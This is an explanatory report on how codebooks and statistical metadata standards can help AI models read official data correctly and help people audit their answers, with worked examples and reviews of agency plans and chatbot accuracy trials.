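# Data documentation written for AI models, and whether it helps people audit them

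## What data documentation says and how a model's misreading stays hidden

Data documentation is the written information a person needs to understand what the numbers in a dataset mean. This descriptive information, called metadata, includes what a column measures, in what unit, for which population and when. The publisher of a survey usually collects the metadata in a codebook, which lists the dataset's variables and the meaning of each code in them. Only people used to read codebooks. Now people also ask AI models questions about data, and the models choose the columns, write the calculation and return a figure. Data publishers have started to plan documentation with these models in mind, as Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) do for US agencies in *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*.

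Better documentation may well make the models' answers more accurate, but that would not by itself help anyone see how a model had read the data or notice a misreading.

### What a codebook contains

The DDI Alliance maintains a metadata standard for social research. Its guide *Create a Codebook* lists the usual contents of a codebook, including variable labels, missing-value codes, frequency counts, notes and statements of the population covered. The same information can be in a PDF for people to read or in a structured file that software can process.

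IPUMS USA's *UHRSWORK* record, for example, documents a variable on weekly working hours in US census data and the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey.

| Part of the record | Entry for usual weekly hours |
|---|---|
| Definition | Hours per week that the respondent usually worked |
| Unit | Hours, as a two-digit number |
| Population covered | People aged 16 and over who worked in the past year |
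| Reference period | Census: the previous calendar year. ACS: the previous 12 months |
| Special codes | 00 = not applicable; 99 = 99 hours, the top code |
| Quality notes | Rules for editing inconsistent or implausible answers |

Each line prevents a particular mistake. Anyone who reads 00 as zero hours will include people who did not work in the average, and the mean will be too low. From 2005 to 2015, the ACS editing rules also multiplied an employee's reported weekly hours by five if they were between 5 and 10 and the implied wage was more than $50 an hour. A 40 in the column may therefore have been an 8 on the questionnaire.

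Missing-value codes are numbers that stand in for an absent answer. SAMHSA's *What is a codebook?*, from the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services, gives the simplest case, in which 9 means "Missing Data". Many surveys use several codes to record why an answer is missing. The textbook chapter *Survey data documentation* gives an example from the 2020 American National Election Studies, where −9 means that the person refused to answer and −1 means that the question did not apply. Codes can also change within one series. In IPUMS CPS's *UHRSWORKT*, which covers hours at all jobs in the Current Population Survey, a 0 in the yearly supplements from 1994 to 1998 could mean no hours, hours that vary, or a person outside the question's scope. From 1999, these are coded separately as 0, 997 and 999, respectively.

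Other entries describe survey weights, each of which is the number of people in the population whom one sampled person represents. IHSN's *Person weight (PERWT)* (2025), a catalogue entry for the ACS, says that users must apply the weight to get accurate population figures from any weighted sample. Users may have to read the documentation closely to choose the right weight. The election study has one for analyses that use only pre-election interviews and another for analyses that include post-election interviews, and both add up to the size of the sample, not the population.

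Quality notes help users judge whether a figure is reliable and suitable for their purpose. A short note can settle this. IPUMS CPS, for example, carries a notice that nobody collected the October 2025 data because the US government had shut down. Other notes are published later as errata. Users of the 2004 election study were asked to delete one row, for a respondent who should never have been in the sample. All of this makes documentation long, and the user guide and codebook for the 2020 election study run to 796 pages.

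### How the documentation reaches a model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People usually call it an agent when it has tools that let it write and run code. The simplest way to give a model a codebook is to paste the codebook into the prompt. If the codebook is too long, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a set of documents for relevant passages and puts only those in the prompt. A program can also request data from another system through an interface called an API, and the reply can include metadata along with the figures.

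The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which a data owner runs a server that exposes the data, and AI applications connect to it.

Machine-legible context is documentation structured so that an AI model can find and apply it while working with the data. A scanned codebook three links away from the data file hardly qualifies, even if all its definitions are correct.

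### Five numbers and one missing line

An invented survey of five people records their weekly hours as 35, 40, 38, 38 and 99. The codebook defines 99 in this column as "not known". A model that never sees this definition averages all five numbers and gets 250 / 5 = 50, while a model that applies it leaves out the fifth person and gets 151 / 4 = 37.75.

A mean of fifty hours a week is high but believable. A test for impossible values would also miss the 99, because a week has 168 hours. If the code had been 999, the mean would have been 230 hours a week and somebody would have noticed.

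An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone which reading is right. In the IPUMS USA record, 99 is a real answer from someone who works very long hours. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, NORC's *Appendix L* gives 98 as "Don't know" and 99 as "No answer". The average for the five invented people is 37.75 under the General Social Survey's codes and 50 under the IPUMS codes, where an analyst who drops the 99 leaves out the person who works the most. A model that has learned to treat 99 as missing will read the General Social Survey correctly but misread IPUMS USA.

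The mistake can be harder to notice in real files than in the invented one. For hours worked last week, the counts in NORC's appendix add up to 37,506 people who gave a number, plus 50 under code 98 and 204 under code 99. The unweighted mean of the real answers is 41.3 hours, if the top group of 89 hours or more counts as 89. Including the two codes as if they were hours raises the mean to 41.7, which hardly any reader would question.

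Getting the code right is not enough either. Suppose the invented person who works 40 hours represents 300 people in the population and the other three with known hours represent 100 each. The population mean is then 38.5, and 37.75 is correct only for the sample.

### Why nothing looks wrong

A hidden misinterpretation is a wrong or unstated reading of the data that leaves no visible sign in the answer. Missing-value codes are a common source. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "disguised missing value" for a placeholder that lies within the range a column allows and so looks valid. People often recognise −99 as a placeholder, but it is harder for automated methods to detect, especially where the metadata are poor. A placeholder that occurs only a few times and fits the other values may be impossible to detect.

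A crash or a missing file stops the work, but a wrong result that looks normal may go unnoticed. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an AI agent for data analysis, scored zero on test tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), the agent returned a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. These silent errors occurred in 38% of all 1,054 tasks. One task in the study required two top-five rankings side by side. An agent joined every row of one ranking to every row of the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows.

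Models can mishandle data even when they have the metadata. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer the variable names, labels and code meanings from a British cohort study, along with detailed instructions for preparing the data. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced usable output, wrote 1 where the missing-value code −1 belonged in the income variable, and its scripts ran without warnings. In a regression of income at age 32 on paid work at age 19, the coefficient moved from −£38.64, which was clearly negative, to +£10.60, which was indistinguishable from zero.

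The best model in the test, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced the correct coefficients exactly with the same metadata, so the weaker model's errors came from how it applied the documentation. The errors showed up only in a cell-by-cell comparison with a dataset that experienced researchers had already prepared. Someone who asks a model for help does not normally have such a dataset.

### Three things that documentation might change

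Documentation might change how often the model makes errors, whether its output states which interpretation of the data it used, and whether a person can check its work. There is good evidence that these don't always change together, so a study that measures only one doesn't show how documentation affects the others.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four current models on turning questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One question asked for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. Both are reasonable readings of the question. Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of such requests, each with one wording that left the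 choice open and a separate wording that specified each reading.

When the wording made the intended reading clear, the models were right in 80% to 98% of cases. When it left more than one reading open, they mentioned the choice in only 38% to 70%, although the prompt had asked them to state any assumption that mattered. So a model can be good at calculation and still not tell the user what it calculated. When a model did state its reading, that reading matched its SQL in at least 99% of responses. In the film example, the user needs a definition of the measure. A codebook entry for each column would not have helped much, since the price and the rental period are both already clear.

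Agents can also fail to flag missing column definitions. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) disguised the column to predict in 51 prediction tasks by giving it a neutral name and adding a plausible decoy. Five agents built their models on the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks, about what guessing between two equally plausible columns would give. They flagged the ambiguity in none of those cases. Although the agents were poor at knowing when to ask, they recovered much of the lost performance when they could ask one question and get a truthful answer, which suggests that they could use the missing definition well enough once they had it.

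An unstated choice can mislead even when the calculations are correct. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, two participants made line charts of film budgets and takings that were almost identical but showed opposite trends. One chart used the yearly mean and the other the yearly total.

An audit is a person's check of what a model did with the data, using records and sources as well as the answer. An auditor can do very little with "The average is 37.75 hours." A checkable claim is specific enough to trace to a particular source value or query, such as "37.75 hours is the unweighted mean of four records, leaving out one with code 99, not known." The auditor can open the file, count the records and look up the code, for which she needs the codebook as much as the model did. If a model counts 99 as hours and its answer shows this, anyone with the codebook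 can catch the error immediately.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

A simple formula puts error and checking together. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that someone checks, and d the chance that a check finds the error. A person catches a wrong answer only by checking it and finding the fault, which happens with probability cd. The share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught is therefore

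e(1 − cd).

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | e | c | d | Wrong and uncaught, as a share of all answers | Share of errors that go uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Documentation, same amount of checking | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.056 | 70% |
| Documentation, a tenth checked | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 94% |

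In the second case, documentation reduces the model's errors and gives the checker something to check against. In the third, people have come to trust the answers and check only one in ten. They still receive fewer wrong answers than at the start, about 7.5 in a hundred compared with 16. But they miss nearly all the errors the model still makes, which could matter a great deal where one wrong figure can do serious harm.

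With a smaller gain in accuracy, the number of uncaught errors can rise. If documentation lowered e only from 0.20 to 0.17 and people then stopped checking, 17 answers in a hundred would be wrong and uncaught, one more than before. Checks caught a fifth of the errors in the starting case (cd = 0.2), so documentation has to remove at least a fifth of them to make up for the loss of checking.

Real values of c and d have to come from studies of people checking AI analyses. The overall rate of checking is a poor estimate of c, because people are more likely to recheck a figure that seems odd. A hidden misinterpretation does not seem odd, so c may well be lower for these errors than for others.

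The error rate also has a weakness, because it assumes that each question has one right answer. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in BIRD, a standard test of database querying, that have two valid readings, although the test accepts only one. The four models scored 25% against the official answers and 57% when either reading counted. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia had made a transaction with a certain bank. The official answer is 2,260 because it counts an account again for every matching row. Counting each account once gives 55.

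## Statistical agencies' plans for metadata that AI systems can use

Statistical agencies had standard metadata formats long before people asked chatbots about data, and most of their plans for AI build on these formats. The agencies want to describe each variable in more detail and make the descriptions easier for programs to fetch. A proposal from Statistics Finland also adds rules about which questions a model should leave unanswered. The main aim is for models to use official figures correctly. Some of these measures could also help people check a model's work, but the agencies have written little about that.

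### What the existing standards record

DDI is a standard for survey datasets. The DDI Alliance's *DDI-Codebook (DDI-C)*, which reached version 2.6 in April 2026, has fields for a study's authors, methods, sources and conditions of access. It also has fields for each variable's source, derivation, data type and restrictions. A DDI file can also hold counts of valid and missing answers and weighted and unweighted frequencies, as the World Bank's *Chapter 6 Microdata* explains.

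Those counts are useful for an audit. In the General Social Survey example, a correct average of weekly hours covers 37,506 people. If a model reports an average over 37,760 records, anyone can tell from the two totals that the average included codes for missing answers, without reading the model's script. This check works only if the model reports how many records it used, which a metadata standard can't ensure.

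SDMX is an international standard for describing, exchanging and querying statistical data and metadata. Agencies mostly use it for aggregate figures, such as one country's unemployment rate in one year. The training unit *Essential SDMX concepts* calls the number the measure. Dimensions such as country, age group and year identify the number, and attributes add information about it, such as a footnote or a code that marks it as provisional. *The role of SDMX in official statistics* describes how agencies set out the dimensions, attributes and permitted codes in a data structure definition, and how they can attach longer explanations called reference metadata.

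Dimensions are always mandatory in SDMX, but an agency can make an attribute optional. A file can therefore meet the standard without indicating that a figure is provisional.

DCAT is a web standard for data catalogues, and US agencies use a version called DCAT-US. A record describes a whole dataset, including its publisher, licence, time period and date of last change. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), DCAT has no place for the meaning of individual variables and can only point to a separate data dictionary. A model with only the DCAT record might find the right survey but have no definition for a code such as 99 in its data.

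### One indicator written in two ways

The World Bank publishes a youth unemployment series under the label "Unemployment, youth total (% of total labor force ages 15-24) (modeled ILO estimate)". The ILO is the International Labour Organization. The World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025), a paper for the UN Statistical Commission, lists a value of 4.5% for Thailand in 2023. A note for human readers could be:

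> In Thailand in 2023, 4.5% of the labour force aged 15 to 24 was unemployed. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is unemployed. The ILO estimated the figure with a statistical model. The World Bank's database showed this value on 28 February 2025.

The table below has much the same information as a structured record. It uses simplified SDMX terms, and a real record would have codes instead of most of the words.

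| Part of the record | Role in SDMX | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Dimension | Youth unemployment rate |
| Country | Dimension | Thailand |
| Age group | Dimension | 15 to 24 |
| Sex | Dimension | Total |
| Year | Dimension | 2023 |
| Value | Measure | 4.5 |
| Unit | Attribute | % of the labour force in this age group |
| Status | Attribute | Modelled estimate |
| Source | Attribute | ILO, published by the World Bank |
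| Meaning of "unemployed" | Reference metadata | Link to the ILO's definition |

Suppose a model answers that 4.5% of all young people in Thailand are unemployed. The unit line shows that this is wrong because the percentage excludes young people outside the labour force, such as students who are not looking for work. A reader could also find the mistake with the written note. A practical advantage of the structured version is that software can generate the note from it, so the agency has only one text to correct.

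Both versions describe the figure but not how a model used it, so an auditor has to learn that from the model's answer or its logs.

### Fitness for use before AI

A definition also needs to come with some indication of how far users can rely on the figure. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of specialists from US agencies, wrote a common framework for this before chatbots became popular. *A Framework for Data Quality* (FCSM 20-04, 2020) groups 11 dimensions of quality into three domains.

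| Domain | What it covers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Whether the data meet users' needs | Relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality, granularity |
| Objectivity | Whether the data are accurate, unbiased and clearly presented | Accuracy and reliability, coherence |
| Integrity | Whether the producer keeps to scientific standards and protects the data | Scientific integrity, credibility, computer and physical security, confidentiality |

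Accuracy is only part of this, because an accurate figure can still be unsuitable. A modelled annual estimate of youth unemployment may be good enough for comparing countries but useless for finding out whether unemployment rose last month. Improving one dimension can also worsen another. Making a figure more accurate may delay its release, and making it more detailed can make individuals easier to identify.

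The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends giving different readers different amounts of information about data quality. Analysts should get a description of every significant threat to quality and its likely consequences. Occasional users, who mostly read tables and reports, should get a short account of the most serious limitations.

AI models complicate this arrangement because they can read the full technical documentation but often answer occasional users, who see only the limitations that the model includes. The agency has no way of knowing whether its warnings reached anyone.

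### The Commerce Department's guidelines

The U.S. Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, publishes more than 150,000 open datasets. The stated aims of its January 2025 guidelines are for generative AI systems to give accurate, properly represented and properly sourced figures when an answer needs Commerce data, and to prefer the department's data to unofficial sources.

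The department wants models to fetch current statistics from the official source and cite it. It advises against letting them recall statistics from their training data, because models generate text by probability and the figures keep changing.

Many of its recommendations concern metadata for individual variables. Publishers should describe how variables depend on each other, give margins of error and distinguish the different reasons for a missing value. They should also use the standard missing-value marker for each file format. In the invented survey of five people, that might mean replacing the 99 with an empty cell, so that ordinary software would leave the fifth person out of the average. The reason for the missing value needs a separate entry, because an empty cell doesn't show whether the person refused to answer or the question didn't apply.

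The department tells publishers to label an unknown property of a dataset "unknown" rather than delete the line. It also tells them not to use PDFs for data or documentation, because programs have trouble extracting the contents reliably.

The department comes closest to discussing verification in its advice on persistent identifiers, which are permanent references to a particular dataset, version or document. It calls them "vital for verifying AI models' outcomes". Several other recommendations could also help with verification, but usually only under conditions the publisher does not control.

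| Recommended measure | Use to a model | Use to a person who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifiers and version numbers | It can retrieve the intended release | She can open the same release if the answer cites it |
| Code meanings for each variable | It can leave out a 99 that means "No answer" | She can look up the code once she knows which variable the model used |
| Open code for the agency's own processing | It has a working example of how to read the file | She can see how the agency made the data, but not how the model used them |
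| Metadata in each API reply | It has the definitions when it needs them | She can read them too if the application saves or displays the reply |

A checker can use an identifier to find the right file, but she still has to find out what the model did with it. A model could cite the exact release of the General Social Survey and still include in its average every 99 that stands for a missing answer.

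As a fallback, the U.S. Department of Commerce suggests that a system without access to live data could write an API query for the user to run. This might help more with checking, because the user could see the variable, place and year in the request. The department also proposes libraries of common questions, each with an ideal answer and the relevant API call. Testers could compare a model's query with the correct one, which would reveal cases where the model got the right number from the wrong table.

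When the department issued the guidelines, it had no measure of how ready a dataset was for AI, and it lists such a measure as future work. It also lists digital signatures, which would let anyone confirm that a file came from the agency and that nobody had altered it.

### From machine-readable to machine-understandable data

In FCSM 25-03, a May 2025 paper for the same federal committee, Hoppe and colleagues worry that agencies could treat the Commerce guidelines as advice only about file formats. Data are machine-readable if a program can load and process them, and machine-understandable if it can also find out what they mean, for instance that 99 stands for a missing answer.

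The OPEN Government Data Act already requires US agencies to publish machine-readable data "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". Hoppe and colleagues want agencies to go further and assess new metadata against the three domains of the 2020 framework.

"Understandable" may promise too much, however, since the weakest model in the British cohort study misapplied a code whose meaning it had.

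Hoppe and colleagues propose a programme of experiments in three steps:

1. Agencies ask a range of chatbots for official figures, such as recent unemployment rates. They record the sources and the errors and look for likely causes, such as ambiguous metadata or outdated training data.
2. They improve one or two important data products. An API might return units, descriptions and update times with every figure, or offer a short summary in reply to "describe this dataset". Agencies could also try MCP, as a later federal pilot did with spending and health data.
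3. They share the results across government, develop a common toolkit and start again.

The experiments would be more informative if agencies gave the same model the same questions on the same day, with and without the new metadata. If an agency tests chatbots in January, improves its metadata and tests again in December, the chatbots will have changed as well, and better answers may have nothing to do with the metadata.

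Hoppe and colleagues suggest measuring the accuracy and relevance of answers and the time that developers save. They also want the first assessment to compare how models and human analysts use metadata, which could show agencies where models typically go wrong. This comparison would be a form of oversight, but it would not help someone who wants to know how a model got a particular answer.

Agencies could also test how well people catch a model's errors. The added cost would be modest, since they will collect wrong answers in the first step anyway. They could mix these with correct answers, show them to two groups of people, and give only one group the metadata and the model's query. The difference in the share of errors each group finds would show how much the documentation helps people find errors.

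### Statistics Finland's context layer

Better descriptions of each variable don't help much if the user's question has several possible meanings. *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Official Statistics and AI-Mediated Use* (Piela, 2026), a Statistics Finland paper for the 2026 Nordic Statistical Meeting, uses the example "How has youth unemployment developed in recent years?" To answer this, a system needs an age group, a definition of unemployment, a period, a data source and information on whether the figures are comparable over time.

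An invented country shows how much can depend on the definition. Between two years, 100 young people leave the labour force, perhaps to study.

| Young people in an invented country | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All young people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In the labour force | 500 | 400 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 44 |
| Unemployed as a share of the labour force | 10% | 11% |
| Unemployed as a share of all young people | 5% | 4.4% |

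The usual youth unemployment rate rose, while the number of unemployed young people and their share of all young people fell. A chatbot could report any of these trends with correct arithmetic. Piela treats this as a problem of statistical validity as well as language, because a fluent answer can hide the use of a measure that does not suit the question.

The difficulty grows when a system combines tables. Agencies often design each table for a particular publication, with its own population, classification and reference period. Even if each table is correct, nothing in the files shows whether a program can validly combine them.

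Piela proposes a semantic layer, which is a maintained set of definitions that links everyday terms to the correct measures, tables and calculations. It would list the ways people talk about youth unemployment, connect them to official measures and mark the points where the system has to ask what the user means. A wider context layer would include these definitions and add sources, quality notes and limits on use. For youth unemployment, it might contain rules like these invented ones:

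- If the question has no age group or measure, the system asks the user to choose.
- The system must not divide the number of job seekers registered at employment offices by the labour force from a household survey, because the two sources count different people.
- The system declines to give a rate for a small town if the survey has too few respondents there.

In this design, the model can access the tables only by calling approved functions. These find the official concept, choose an indicator, check that the question makes statistical sense, retrieve the values and attach the relevant notes. Piela does not want the model to decide on its own which data to retrieve or how to interpret them.

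The paper is a proposal and has no test results. There is some reason to expect written rules to help, since the agents in *Ambig-DS* did much better when they could ask a question. A rule can trigger a question even when the model fails to detect the problem, but only if an expert foresaw that problem. Users may also lose patience with a system that keeps asking questions when other chatbots answer at once.

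The context layer could also make audits easier. Each call to an approved function would contain the measure, the age group and the years, so an auditor could trace these from a saved copy of the call. Experts could review a limited set of definitions more easily than thousands of separate queries, but a wrong definition would affect every answer that relied on it. Piela wants evaluations to cover whether a system communicates sources and quality and whether it asks or declines when it should, but the proposal doesn't include a test of whether users can spot a wrong reading.

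### International plans

The World Bank's paper, submitted to the UN Statistical Commission in March 2025, proposes common metadata standards and tools, technical support for data producers in low- and middle-income countries, and guidance for companies that republish official data. It also supports systems that query official databases directly, such as the IMF's StatGPT.

The World Bank addresses the idea of people checking AI answers more directly than the other organisations do, and it is sceptical of it. Companies present chatbots as a way for people without technical skills to get data, then tell the same people to verify the answers. The World Bank thinks developers should be responsible for the quality of the figures.

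This is a strong argument against leaving the checks to casual users, but it does not rule out checks by journalists, analysts or the agencies' own staff. The UN's principles for official statistics entitle agencies to comment on misuse of their figures, and agencies can hardly do that unless they know which figure and which definition a model used.

Companies that republish data can make a figure harder to trace by changing its label. The World Bank found its "Gini Index", a measure of inequality, on Google's Data Commons as "Gini Index of Economic Activity of a Population". The site credited the World Bank, but the World Bank's catalogue has no indicator with that name.

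The World Bank also suggests adding notes to values that are unusual but correct. Chad's exchange rate, for example, has a peak in 1994 because of a 50% devaluation of the CFA franc. A note would make a model less likely to discard the peak as an error, and would explain it to a person checking the model's chart.

The eight international organisations that sponsor SDMX agreed on a joint statement about AI at a conference in Rome in autumn 2025. In the current text on the SDMX website, they commit to testing technologies and governance arrangements for bringing official data into AI systems, and to investigating MCP and a "Global Trusted Data Commons". In another version on the site, they commit to building the commons, not just investigating it. The statement covers trust, access and use by machines, but not how a person would check an AI system's answer.

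Many agencies have more basic problems. The SDMX summary of the Rome conference mentions gaps in metadata quality and staff capacity, particularly where resources are short. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 14 national statistical offices have a working group for 2026 and 2027, coordinated by Chile's office, with the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC) as its secretariat. According to ECLAC's *Readiness of data and metadata for Artificial Intelligence*, the group will compare the main standards, recommend one, try it on a basic set of indicators from one office, and then produce a practical guide for the region. The group's stated objectives cover publication for AI applications but do not mention audits.

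### When a model helps write the documentation

All these plans require more metadata, and metadata is slow to write. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and compiles statistics on credit, property prices and exchange rates, has used AI to speed up the work. *Enhancing metadata with generative AI* (Bogdanova, Erdem and colleagues, 2024) reports that a statistician can spend several minutes validating one short text about how the BIS compiled a series. The BIS published the paper in July 2026, but it was written for a conference in August 2024 and describes work with models of that time.

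In their tool, the BIS Metadata AI Editor, a statistician uploads an SDMX file and selects the field to edit. The tool sends the text to an OpenAI model, along with instructions and reference files such as the BIS's editing rules or the exact names of its member central banks. The model returns a revised text for each series. The statistician can see the changes and accept them, reverse them or write something else, and the tool saves the result in a new SDMX file.

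The BIS has also tested a search assistant that uses a language model to match a user's question to a dataset by its description. One model can therefore work from text that another model has edited. Bogdanova and colleagues describe this as a circle and warn that a wrong entry could keep feeding back into later systems. They add that organisations usually apply weaker quality checks to metadata than to data.

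The BIS editor mainly brings existing text into line with house rules, but other organisations go further. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* describes a programme in which models rewrite the names and definitions of indicators and check the metadata for completeness and coherence. The SDMX business case promotes automated metadata creation. *Wiesbaden Side Meeting* (Rizzolo, 2026), a notice from a Statistics Canada specialist, describes how existing standards could guide AI agents that draft metadata.

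This creates a problem for oversight, because auditors rely on the documentation to catch a model's mistakes. For example, a model might shorten the label for Thailand's youth unemployment from "% of total labor force ages 15-24" to "% of people ages 15-24". Another model might then answer that 4.5% of young people in Thailand are unemployed. An auditor could catch this error using the original label, but the shortened label matches the answer, so she would have to check the ILO's definition to find out that both are wrong.

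The earlier formula for uncaught errors, e(1 − cd), can include this. In it, e is the error rate, c the share of errors that someone checks and d the chance that a check succeeds. Let s be the share of wrong answers whose error is also in the documentation. A check against the documentation alone cannot find those errors, so the share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught becomes

e(1 − cd(1 − s)).

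With the earlier invented values of e = 0.08, c = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the result is 0.056 if the documentation shares none of the errors and 0.068 if it shares half of them. Even if people checked every answer and found every error that the documentation could reveal, a share es of the answers would still be wrong, which is 4 in every 100 in the second case.

A second model may be a poor reviewer for a similar reason, because it may tend to misunderstand the same things as the first. Suppose the first model gets 20 of 400 definitions wrong. A reviewer that misses one in 20 errors would let through one wrong definition, but if it shares the first model's misunderstandings and misses 12 in 20, it would let through 12.

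These numbers are invented, and it is unclear how often models and documentation share errors in practice. Bogdanova and colleagues give no error rates for the BIS editor. People make mistakes in codebooks too, and a model's draft may well be better than an empty field. The risk is probably lower when a model edits text a person wrote, as at the BIS, than when it writes a definition from a variable name and a few values. The risk also depends a lot on the reviewer. A statistician who compares the draft with the original questionnaire can catch an error she would miss if she read the draft only for style.

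Piela suggests that experts should focus on decisions that affect interpretation rather than review every metadata field by hand. That is a sensible use of their time, but it may be hard to tell in advance which edits matter. The shorter label for Thailand, for example, changes the population that the percentage describes, even though it looks like routine tidying.

Agencies can reduce the risk by keeping the original text, marking the fields that a model drafted and recording who approved them. The U.S. Department of Commerce already recommends version control for documentation. With both versions of the label, an auditor could see when the words "labor force" disappeared and ask why.

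## Chatbots asked for official figures, and the IMF's StatGPT

When someone asks a chatbot for last year's economic growth, an agency has usually already published the number, so the chatbot only has to find the right figure and copy it. General chatbots have often failed at this. Some never reached the official data, and others misread it. Better documentation can help with misreading, but it does little for a chatbot that never opens the source.

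The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has built StatGPT, a system that fetches figures from official databases so the model does not have to produce them itself. This should prevent most invented numbers, but users can still get an official figure for something they did not ask about.

### A table of growth rates

*StatGPT*, an IMF paper by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues from March 2026, tested how well general chatbots deliver official statistics. The prompt asked for a table of economic growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular forecasting report. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the design and the results for ChatGPT.

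| Set-up | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All runs in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation for each run | 10 | 17% |
| All runs in one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages are probably shares of individual figures that were correct, because shares of fully correct tables across five runs could only be multiples of 20%. A complete table has 56 figures (seven countries times eight years), so 14% would mean about eight were right.

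The differences between the set-ups are hard to interpret. A chatbot's input includes its earlier replies in the same conversation, and it may repeat them, so ten runs in one conversation are closer to one trial than to ten. The runs with the report also shared a conversation, and there were only five of them, so the results don't establish that the report made ChatGPT worse. But a chatbot that could reliably find and copy the right row would have scored close to 100%, so loading the report did not solve the problem.

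The scores alone don't show why, but there are several likely reasons. The report is long and laid out for people. When software extracts the text of a printed table, it can lose the link between a number and its row and column. Suppose a row has the numbers 1.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1 under the headings "2010–17 average", "2018", "2019" and "2020". If the model mistakes 1.5 for the 2018 figure, it can put the later numbers in the wrong years too, and return figures that appear in the report but are wrong for the years it gives.

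The chatbot may also have searched the report and placed only a few passages in the prompt, without the table it needed. Even with the right table in the prompt, a model can still give a number from an older edition in its training data, because an ordinary chatbot has no mechanism that forces it to copy the figure. Verhulst and Zable argue in Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* that spreadsheets and static tables limit what AI systems can retrieve, while an API can return the exact published figure.

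Testers could tell these explanations apart by saving the text that reached the model. If that text included the correct row and its headings but the answer was still wrong, the model misread them. If the row or headings were missing, the extraction or search failed, and a better definition of growth would not have helped.

Wrong figures from chatbots are often hard to notice. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) describes a test in which a chatbot asked about government debt returned 117.1. The October 2024 edition of the *World Economic Outlook* listed 123.256 for gross debt, which is everything the government owes, and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts some of its financial assets. The chatbot's number matches neither, but it lies between them and looks reasonable. Tebrake's biggest fear is that people will get data from chatbots because they are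 easy to use and the results look plausible, and will ignore the disclaimers.

For now, Tebrake and colleagues suggest that users start with a broad question, then narrow the conversation to one dataset, and only then ask for particular figures. This also makes the choice of dataset visible, but users have to know to do this.

### One question about British growth in 1973

*Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (Market Research Society, 2025) describes a small British trial in which Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the UK's quarterly percentage change in GDP in 1973. They ran the tests on 4 and 5 June 2025 and compared the answers with figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The trial is useful because they kept screenshots of each tool's answer and, in many cases, its sources.

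| Source of the figures | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT, first attempt | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |

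Llama had no source to consult and gave four different sets of numbers in four runs. Copilot got everything right on its second attempt with the same prompt. ChatGPT declined to answer when the testers tried again on a later day.

ChatGPT's first answer was nearly right because it seems to have correctly copied official figures from an older edition of the series. It cited an ONS page on which the series ends in 2018. The ONS had since revised the first two quarters of 1973 by 0.1 points each, but the old page was still on its website at an almost identical address. Statisticians call each edition of a revised series a vintage, and a reader can't tell from "5.0%" which vintage it belongs to.

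Anthropic's Claude found the right ONS page but had the yearly figures instead of the quarterly ones, and it declined to answer. Declining is better than guessing for someone who needs a reliable figure.

Google's search summary is harder to explain, since the correct ONS page was the first link below it. One clue is the 3.7% for the fourth quarter. The four official quarterly rates compound to 3.7% over the year:

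1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037.

The summary may therefore have used growth since the same quarter a year earlier, when the question was about growth since the previous quarter. If so, at least one of its figures was genuine, but the tool misread what it measured. A line of metadata with the comparison period would have helped both the tool and anyone checking it.

In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributes the errors mainly to search algorithms that chose old pages. He also says there are many kinds of GDP, though it had seemed a simple thing to ask for. When the testers came back in September, Gemini and Google's search gave consistent answers. The trial used only one question, so it can't provide an error rate, and the tools have changed a lot since then. But the old pages and the different versions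 of GDP still exist, so newer tools could make the same mistakes.

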